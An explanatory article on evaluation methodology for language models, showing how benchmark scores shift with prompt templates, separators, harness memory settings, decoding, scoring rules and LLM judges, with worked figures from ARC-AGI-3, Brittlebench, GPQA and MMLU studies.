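# Testing whether benchmark results hold across prompts, retrieval setups and adversarial inputs

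## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. To test a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment), a tester runs it on every item and usually reports the percentage it got right. Researchers rank models by this score, and companies advertise it. But the tester also decides how to word the request, what else to give the model, how long to let it work and what to accept as a correct answer, and any of these decisions can change the score.

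In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they finish in few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% on the same games with the "Provider Adapter" harness. A harness is the software that builds the prompts, runs the model, supplies tools and context, and records the results.

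The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary when the conversation grows too long. OpenAI had already argued for these two settings that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every move. With both settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, but ARC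 Prize's own runs of Astra also support it.

The two headline scores come from runs that also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, so they are not quite a clean comparison. At "max" effort, Astra scores 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter harness. The scores are 54.8% and 99.9% at "high", and 35.2% and 96.7% at "none". Oddly, the Standard score at "low" is 17.5%, about half the score at "none". ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation once, without averaging, so the table doesn't show how much of that dip is due to chance.

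Both headline numbers are sound for their own purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many people, including TNW itself, set the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the two scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

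### From test question to score

An ordinary multiple-choice question is easier to follow by hand than a game, and it passes through most of the same steps. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public codebases that run it with four different prompt templates, a prompt template being the fixed text into which the software inserts each item. Here is an invented item in the template from lm-evaluation-harness, a codebase by the research group EleutherAI:

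```
What is the correct answer to this question: A buffer contains equal
concentrations of a weak acid (pKa 4.8) and its conjugate base.
What is its pH?
Choices:
(A) 2.4
(B) 4.8
(C) 7.0
(D) 9.6
Let's think step by step:
```

And here is the same item in the template that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models:

```
A buffer contains equal concentrations of a weak acid (pKa 4.8) and its
conjugate base. What is its pH?

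(A) 2.4
(B) 4.8
(C) 7.0
(D) 9.6

Express your final answer as the corresponding option 'A', 'B', 'C', or 'D'.
```

The correct answer is B with both templates. Only EleutherAI's template includes an invitation to reason, and only OpenAI's includes an instruction on how to state the answer.

Many testers also put worked examples (other questions with their answers) before the item to show the model what they expect. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five examples per subject for every model it tested on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Another tester could use different examples or none.

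Next comes decoding, the step that turns the model's predictions into text. At each point the model assigns a raw score zᵢ to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software converts these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and the model should write the same reply every time. At T = 1, the software draws from the model's own distribution, and replies vary. EleutherAI's code queries commercial models at temperature 0 by default, while OpenAI's gpt-oss code defaults to 1.0. Replies can still vary at temperature 0, because a provider's servers process requests in batches and the batching alone can change an output.

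The model then produces its output, which may be one letter or two pages of chemistry. A scorer, which is either a rule or a model, finds the answer in that output (answer extraction) and compares it with the answer key.

### Three ways to mark the answer

The cheapest method lets the model write nothing at all. The scorer feeds in the prompt, reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the tokens A, B, C and D as the next one, and takes the highest as the model's choice. Some implementations compare the full text of the options instead of the letters, adding up log-probabilities token by token:

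log P(option) = Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | prompt, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Every term in that sum is zero or negative, so longer options tend to score lower than shorter ones, and some testers divide by length to compensate. Either way, it is always clear which option the model picked. However, the model can't work through the problem before answering, and the tester needs access to probabilities that many companies do not provide. Stanford CRFM stopped using the method for MMLU because of this lack of access, citing the interface to Anthropic's Claude 3.

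It instead adopted a generated letter. The model writes a reply, and the software searches it for an answer, typically with a regular expression, a pattern such as "the word Answer, a colon, then one letter from A to D". This works with any model that returns text and lets the model reason before answering, but the pattern has to cover the ways models phrase their answers.

The remaining option is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the reply agrees with the correct answer. Judges can handle loosely phrased replies, and they may be the only practical option for open-ended questions. But Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on the score, so the judge's accuracy needs checking too.

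Suppose a model has to answer the buffer question immediately and gives C a probability of 0.46 and B 0.41. The probability scorer takes C as its answer and marks it wrong. If the same model can reason in writing first, it writes that the pH equals the pKa when the concentrations are equal, and ends with "so the pH is 4.8". An LLM judge marks that right, but a rule that looks for a letter finds none and marks it wrong. Only the letter rule made a marking error, because the probability scorer correctly recorded a different answer that the model gave under different conditions.

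### Configurations, and why benchmarks fix one

A configuration is everything besides the model and the test questions that affects a score: template, worked examples, decoding settings, documents, tools and scoring rule. If s(m, qᵢ, c) is the mark that model m gets on item qᵢ under configuration c, the benchmark score over n items is

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(m, qᵢ, c)

and a published result is the value of S at one particular c. Other writers have other names for much the same thing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party testers from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, has "evaluation protocol".

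The same benchmark can be run in different configurations. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three codebases for MMLU alone, which the company ran on the same models to compare the rankings. Testers also don't control the whole configuration. When Epoch AI ran one of the gpt-oss models through several hosting companies, the reasoning-effort setting never reached one of the hosts, so the model performed the same there at all three levels. A tester who used only that host would have mistakenly reported that effort makes no difference.

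Benchmarks usually fix a single configuration, mostly because of cost. Every extra template, repeat run or harness multiplies the cost, which is already high on the newest benchmarks. The twelve Astra runs in ARC Prize's table (two harnesses at six effort levels) cost roughly $358,500 in total. Each cost more than $17,000, although ARC Prize has a stated cap of $10,000 per run.

Comparability is the better reason to fix the configuration. If every model gets the same prompt and the same marking, a gap between two scores cannot come from one model having had an easier prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants marking to be identical across models in all cases. It says that how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the aim, because a model's result with a prompt that works badly for it is weak evidence of what it could do with a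 suitable one. Stanford CRFM, which set out to standardise MMLU, still made an exception to its common prompts for Claude.

In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings that every customer of a provider can switch on. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, and accepts it so long as testers clearly report settings and cost. That seems a fair compromise, but it depends on people quoting those details along with the score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9%. Common rules for such reporting are at an early stage. NIST, the United States standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in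 January 2026 that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### What one score leaves open

A reader of a score from one configuration may want to know any of three further things, each of which requires a different test and summary.

A benchmark score can depend on choices that another competent tester might have made differently, such as using OpenAI's template instead of EleutherAI's or choosing other worked examples. Running the same prompt again does not show how much those choices matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, distinguishes repeating a template, which checks that the computation is repeatable, from changing the wording, option order or decoding settings, which checks the measurement procedure itself. The natural summary is a typical score across sensible configurations, with an error bar. The error bar matters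 because small benchmarks are noisy even when the prompt is fixed. A model that gets about 77% of 198 questions right has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the averages ranged from 74% to 80% and were statistically indistinguishable, although format effects on other models and tasks have been far larger.

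A typical score is only meaningful across configurations that are interchangeable. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The average, 81.3%, is far from both and would mislead a buyer who planned to use either harness. ARC Prize is right to publish the two scores separately.

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and the software places them in the model's context to help it answer. Measuring how much the documents help requires comparing the RAG score with the closed-book score, which is the model's score without retrieved documents, on the same items with the same scorer. If a model scores 80% with RAG and 78% closed-book, the documents added almost nothing; if it scores 40% closed-book, they doubled its score. The comparison should go item by item, because documents can also turn right answers wrong, which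 matters to anyone deploying the system. On 200 items, a rise from 60% to 70% could mean that 20 wrong answers became right, or that 50 became right while 30 formerly right answers became wrong.

An average score is nearly useless for judging what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can discard the inputs that don't work and keep one that does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly pairs mean accuracy with typical performance and worst-case statistics with risk assessment. But the worst case found depends on how hard testers search for it. Suppose each attempt to make a model misbehave on a given item has an independent 2% chance of success. Against the same model, an attacker with one attempt per item succeeds on 2% of items, and an attacker with a hundred succeeds on about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Either number could be reported as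 the "attack success rate", because some testers count attempts and others count items.

A summary of adversarial results therefore has to give the worst case found under a stated level of effort. Ulurmak and Kurban note that two attack success rates may not measure the same thing without details such as the attacker's access (fixed prompts only, say, or the model's internal weights), the number of attempts and the stopping rule. They also point out that an open-ended search for failures doesn't show how common those failures are, because the attacker chose the inputs for their effect rather than drawing them from ordinary use. A search that finds no failures covers only the attacks tried, at the effort spent, and a more patient attacker may still succeed.

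## Why a single prompt format makes results fragile

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss and found no clear difference in its score, but earlier models' scores could vary widely with much smaller changes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the wording of its prompts the same and varied only their format, meaning the separators, capital letters, spacing and option labels.

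The researchers used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice, and the rest required the model to sort a text into one of a few classes. For each task, the researchers randomly generated ten formats, using rules for building layouts that a person might plausibly write. One format might put a colon after "Passage" where another had a dash, or number the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. The worked examples and their order stayed fixed. The models were Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

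The median spread, the highest score minus the lowest across the formats tested, was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Some of these differences come down to a couple of characters. One task asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype (gender, profession, race and religion). Accuracy was 4.3% with this format:

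```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

Without the colons, it was 82.6%:

```
passage <text>
 answer <text>
```

Random guessing among four labels would average 25%, so a model that scores 4.3% is not guessing at random. The layout seems to have pushed it towards particular wrong labels. But the version with colons scored higher, 61.2% to 33.2%, when Sclar and colleagues marked the text that the model wrote instead of comparing the probabilities of the labels.

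The 76-point case is extreme, and the median is a better guide to an ordinary task. Ten formats are a small sample, though, and trying more can only widen the spread. The researchers estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. They also tried 320 formats per task on the two most expensive models, using FormatSpread, their procedure for finding the best and worst formats without testing every one in full. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. A compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The problem persisted with larger models, with five worked examples instead of one, and with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

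### When a format suits one model and not another

A format that cost every model the same eight points would make the published scores misleading, but it would leave comparisons between models intact. To see why, split a score into three parts:

S(m, c) = a(m) + b(c) + g(m, c)

Here a(m) is how well model m does on average, b(c) is the help or harm that configuration c does to every model alike, and g(m, c) is whatever remains, the part peculiar to that model in that configuration. Subtract the scores of two models in the same configuration, and b(c) disappears:

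S(m₁, c) − S(m₂, c) = a(m₁) − a(m₂) + g(m₁, c) − g(m₂, c)

Giving every model the same prompt is meant to remove b(c), but the g terms remain. A reader who sees only one configuration can't distinguish their effect from a real difference in ability.

In the 2023 experiment, hardly any formats were good or bad across models, because how well a format worked depended largely on the model. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether the format that worked better for one model also worked better for another. It did for 57% of pairs with LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, 56% with LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B, and 61% with Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Chance would give 50%.

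A rough calculation gives an idea of what this does to a comparison. The standard deviation of accuracy across formats, σ, was about 4 points on a typical task. If scores follow a bell curve, agreement on 57% of format pairs implies a correlation ρ of about 0.23 between the two models. The gap between them then varies across formats with a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)) = 4 × √(2 × 0.77) ≈ 5.0 points.

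If each model had its own randomly chosen format, the figure would be 5.7 points. Using the same format for both models therefore removes little of the noise, though it would remove all of it if the correlation were 1.

Changing the prompt format sometimes changed which model won. The researchers took cases in which one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, and checked whether a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points. This happened with probability 0.141 for LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, and 0.140 for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, both of the opposite results were statistically significant on 1,000 items. The significance test accounts for variation in which questions are sampled, but not for variation in format. Adding questions makes the test easier to pass without showing whether a lead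 would hold under another format, so two teams using different formats could each run the test correctly and publish opposite conclusions.

Sensitivity to prompt format matters little to someone who isn't comparing models. Sclar and colleagues accept that a developer building a product around one prompt can reasonably choose a format that works well enough and keep it.

### How much newer models lose

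LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and many people assumed that layout changes would not affect bigger, better-trained models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers, most of them at Meta, applied fifteen changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They intended the changes to be meaning-preserving, that is, to leave the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged.

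There are four kinds of changes. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words such as "the", and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording. Paraphrasing rewrites the question itself. The table shows the drop in percentage points from the unaltered prompt when prompts include no worked examples. The figures are from the October 2026 version of the paper.

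| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
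| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each entry is the loss from the worst change in its family, so the averages of 2.58 points for Claude and 5.13 for GPT-5 overstate the loss from a typical change. Averaging all the changes within each family, and then averaging the four families, gives a loss of about 1.0 point for Claude and 3.7 for GPT-5. Two of the three kinds of padding raised Claude's score.

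The word-level tests are also harsh. At the default setting, each word in a question has a 50% chance of acquiring a typo, and few users misspell half their words. Romanou and colleagues checked that the questions remained answerable. An LLM judge, which agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, reviewed 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost crucial information. But a question that is still answerable can be much harder to read.

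GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may not carry over to the settings people choose for difficult questions. The losses were also measured on only six benchmarks, so the margin of error is wide, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 12.35 points for the paraphrasing loss. Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.5 is still its maker's latest model.

The abstract reports a drop of up to about 21%, which matches the result for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models. Its accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. A score that low suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. With worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy even more, by 27.3 points.

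For anyone choosing between models, the rankings matter more than the drops in score. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each change, and a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Some of these reorderings are trivial, because two models with nearly equal scores can trade places by chance. Each prompt ran only once, so the 63% includes run-to-run noise.

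Rank correlations show more clearly how much the rankings changed. With six models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Adding extra spaces around punctuation left it at 0.91 on average, so the ranking barely changed. Padding with line breaks lowered it to 0.63, roughly the effect of moving one model three places.

Tasks with written solutions can produce even sharper reversals. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, Qwen3-32B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 65.1% to 53.8% with the unaltered prompt, but Llama led by 65.6% to 53.7% with augmented prompts. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level changes cut both models' scores to below 2%, largely because the models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then failed to run. These results are weaker evidence about prompt formats, since adding a space inside a variable name changes the meaning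 of a program.

Letting the model reason step by step before answering reduces the accuracy loss only slightly. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three word-level changes to the prompts, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without written reasoning and from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with it. These figures exclude questions for which the software failed to extract an answer, which may be one reason the drops are smaller than the word-level losses in the table. An LLM judge also found that the altered prompts lowered the quality of the reasoning, which could explain why reasoning doesn't give more protection.

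Paraphrasing did little harm to the performance of most models, apart from GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope better with natural rewording than with typos, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have put the questions into language that other models handle more easily. The second problem could also affect *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a study of 23 models from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, because Llama-3.3-70B chose the synonyms.

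That study has the advantage of testing vocabulary and sentence structure separately. One version of an item swaps in synonyms, and another changes the syntax, for instance by turning an active verb into a passive one. The study is also stricter than Brittlebench, because the altered text must be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. The items come from MMLU, SQuAD (questions about a passage) and AMEGA (questions about medical guidelines), and the prompts include no worked examples.

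### One character between the examples

The 2023 experiment measured spread one task at a time, but prompt format can also cause very large swings in the overall MMLU score, even though it averages over dozens of subjects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the question mark. MMLU scores varied by 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B, 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

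GPT-4o had the widest spread, 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". Most of that spread comes from the question mark and the colon, as scores with the other 28 characters lie between 61.0% and 78.6%. GPT-4o's figures aren't directly comparable with the other models' because the researchers had no access to its option probabilities and marked its written replies instead.

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same 30 characters changed the open models' scores by only 1.8 to 10.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores varied by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 40 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger model was not more robust there.

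Su and colleagues claim that changing this one character can put any model in the lead. For the three small models, their detailed MMLU results support that claim only if the models can get different separators. When all three get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B never leads. Llama does come first if it gets the exclamation mark (48.0%), Qwen gets the dollar sign (40.1%) and Gemma gets the question mark (30.8%). Someone could make such a comparison by accident when collecting scores from different publications.

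The narrower claim is still a problem for leaderboards, because the choice of separator can change which model ranks higher. The researchers recommend the line break and the exclamation mark as good general choices. Gemma leads Qwen by 54.0% to 52.5% with line breaks but trails it by 60.2% to 65.0% with exclamation marks.

Adding a line to the prompt that names the separator character raised average scores, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8%, but didn't reliably reduce the effect of which character was used. On MMLU, the spread in scores across separators narrowed from 23.5 to 15.7 points for Qwen, barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B (18.3 to 17.5), and grew slightly for Llama-3.1-70B (16.1 to 16.5).

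### Questions with no right answer

Researchers also give language models political and social surveys and treat the replies as evidence of the models' values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three such surveys (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey) with three factual benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench-Easy), using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0.

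A survey has no answer key, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. For each item i and each type of change, the consistency is

Cᵢ = maxᵧ nᵢ(y) / Nᵢ

where nᵢ(y) counts how often the model gave answer y, and Nᵢ is the number of valid prompt variants. If a model answers "agree" to eight variants out of ten, its consistency is 0.8. The mean was 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on belief-style ones.

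| Type of change | Factual | Belief-style |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The figures for option order may overstate its effect. Suppose a model picks 4.8, option B, in the buffer question from the previous section. If the options are reversed, 4.8 becomes option C, and a model that follows the content will now answer C. A tester who compares letters rather than contents will wrongly count this as inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues describe translating answers back to the original options when they substituted new labels, but they don't make clear whether they did so after shuffling. If they compared letters, the figures are low partly because models correctly followed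 the content.

The gap between the two kinds of question doesn't depend on that row, since changes of format alone gave 0.873 on factual questions and 0.743 on belief-style ones. These figures can't be converted into points of accuracy, because a model can change many answers while its score stays the same. The paper also names only model families, without exact versions. On a survey, though, the answers themselves are the result, so a few switches from "agree" to "disagree" can move a model to a different place on a political map, and a researcher who used one prompt wouldn't know. Kamal and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting consistency across prompts alongside any survey score.

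### Possible causes

It is still unclear why a colon or a quotation mark should matter so much. The most directly tested explanation applies to multiple-choice questions, where a model may tend to pick a particular label, such as A, or a particular position, such as the last one, regardless of the option's content. A tester can separate these two tendencies by changing the labels while the options stay in place, or by moving the options while the labels stay in place.

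Kamal and colleagues made both changes. New labels lowered consistency more than paraphrases did, as one would expect if models partly follow labels. Their evidence on position is weaker because of the doubt about shuffled answers. Romanou and colleagues also list earlier studies, by Zheng and colleagues and by Alzahrani and colleagues, that distinguish label bias from position bias. But these biases can't easily explain the whole effect, because Su and colleagues left the options and labels unchanged and still moved MMLU scores by up to 29 points on open models.

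The separator between examples may affect scores because models do better with the separators they saw most often in training. Su and colleagues counted five separators in a public instruction-tuning dataset and found that line breaks made up 67% of the total. The line break was also the best or second-best separator on MMLU for three of their four open models. However, it ranked 25th out of 30 for GPT-4o. The dataset also belongs to a different family of models, Olmo-2, so the counts can't establish why the tested models did better with some separators than others.

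The closest thing to a test of this idea is an experiment that fine-tuned a small Llama model (trained it further) with randomly varying separators. The extra variety brought no consistent improvement, but there was almost nothing to improve, because after ordinary fine-tuning with line breaks, the same model's MMLU scores with all 30 separators were within 1.2 points of each other. A proper test would start with a model that is sensitive to separators, or train otherwise identical models on text with different separators.

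Su and colleagues studied how a format change affects what happens inside a model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to find a key among the examples and return the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The model's attention score for the correct key, a measure of how much that part of the prompt influenced the output, was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. This helps explain how a separator can cause errors on that task, but it doesn't show why the model learned to depend on line breaks or whether the same thing happens on MMLU.

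Sclar and colleagues also found that a classifier given LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the model answered could identify, with at least 98% accuracy, which of ten formats the prompt had used. Tasks on which the formats were easier to tell apart tended to have larger spreads, but the correlation was moderate (0.42 for prompts with one worked example) and doesn't show that one causes the other.

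Typos may lower scores simply because a misspelled word can break into quite different tokens, so two questions that look almost the same to a person can be very different inputs to a model. Romanou and colleagues point this out but don't measure how much of the word-level loss it causes.

A more worrying possibility is that models have memorised the benchmark's wording. MMLU has been public for years, and its questions and answers may be in a model's training data. If a model recognises questions by their exact wording, paraphrasing them should lower its score, while padding that leaves the question intact should lower it much less. In Brittlebench, most models show the opposite pattern, with negligible losses from paraphrases and large ones from padding. GPT-5 fits the prediction better, but it also lost about 4 points when the prompt only gained a persona or an emotional appeal, so memorisation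 doesn't neatly explain its results either. None of these studies tests memorisation directly. A direct test would compare the public questions with new ones of equal difficulty that the model can't have seen, to check whether the same rewording lowers scores less on the new ones.

Some of the apparent sensitivity may also come from the scorer, which can mark a correct answer wrong when a new prompt format changes how the model phrases it.

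## Separating scoring errors from changes in the model's answers

When a score changes between two prompts, evaluators should first check whether the model's answers changed too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a case in which they hadn't. The researchers were testing whether a wrong hint in the prompt would mislead a model. Every reply contained the correct answer, but the scorer marked only 154 of 400 correct without the hint and none of 400 correct with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 points. The replies marked wrong also contained a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the scorer treated as part of the answer. The hint had only affected how often this marker appeared. When the researchers deleted the marker and ran the same scorer again, it marked all 800 replies correct.

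### Replacing the scorer with an LLM judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from poor scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates per benchmark. The multiple-choice templates differ in the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the reply format they request. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they first scored the four open models by comparing the probabilities of the options. They then had the models write replies and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each reply matched the answer key.

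On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When scored by the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost identical figures.

Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the rank correlation between templates, averaged over all pairs.

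| Benchmark | Models | Original scorer | Correlation with original scorer | Correlation with LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | Word overlap | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | Algebraic equivalence | 0.96 | 0.96 |

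The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, has no rule-based scorer to compare with the judge. MATH's original scorer, which simplifies the model's expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the answer in the key, was as stable as the judge. So a tester doesn't always need an LLM judge, provided the rule covers the ways a model might write a correct answer.

Hua and colleagues found similar steadiness in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is from the same generation as the models in the 2023 format experiment. The standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge marked the answers.

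### How far that result reaches

The GPQA-Diamond row is much less reassuring than the ARC-Challenge row. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, and moving one model two places lowers it to 0.4. An average of 0.50 therefore means that the models' order typically differed between two templates even under the judge. Some of these differences could come from near-ties, since small models may score close together on graduate-level questions.

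Near-ties can't explain the changes in individual answers. Three students marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA questions under all twelve templates. The replies were all right or all wrong on only 52% of the questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA, because nearly half the questions got both right and wrong replies even though people did the marking. The criterion is strict, since one odd reply in twelve is enough to fail it, but the variation still matters to someone who asks a question once and gets only one of those replies.

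Treating the ARC-Challenge result as a correction of marking errors is also a problem because, as with the buffer question earlier, switching from option probabilities to a written reply changed the model's task as well as the marking. Five of the twelve templates also require the model to reply in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A scorer that checks for the option immediately after the prompt may therefore be checking where the model was told to write something else. The experiment is good evidence that option probabilities are fragile across templates, but it doesn't show that the model had the correct answers all along.

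NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is a fairer test of that claim because both scorers marked written answers. The rankings were much steadier under the judge than under the word-overlap rule, which gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the correct answer is "50 years".

Scoring errors don't account for all of the score losses in Brittlebench. When Romanou and colleagues left out replies with no extractable answer, Claude Opus 4.5 still lost more than 2 points to word-level changes. This is compatible with the results of Hua and colleagues, who changed the text around the question, because Brittlebench's word-level changes damaged the question itself.

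### Replies the scorer can't read

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured accuracy separately from parseability, the share of replies from which the scorer could extract any answer. Mehta gave four models the same questions from seven benchmarks in five "wrappers", including a plain request, a request for JSON (a structured format that other software can read) and a request for reasoning followed by an answer. The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread in accuracy across wrappers, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index is the spread in parseability. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

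| Model | Accuracy spread | Parseability spread |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON wrapper, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies began with a code fence, a line of punctuation that marks the start of a block of code, although the prompt had prohibited this formatting. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%, which is almost useless as a measure of how many questions Phi-4 can answer correctly. Whether this is a scoring error depends on the purpose of the test, because a developer whose software accepts only bare JSON would be right to count the replies as failures.

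Mehta concludes that parsing failures explain most of the variation in accuracy, but part of that relationship is built in. If unparseable replies count as wrong, then

A = P × q

where A is accuracy, P is the share of replies that the scorer can parse, and q is the accuracy among those replies. Any fall in P lowers A unless q rises to offset it. The test also cut off every reply at 24 tokens, which leaves very little room for a model that has been asked to reason first. Some of the failures may therefore come from the length limit and not from the model's formatting.

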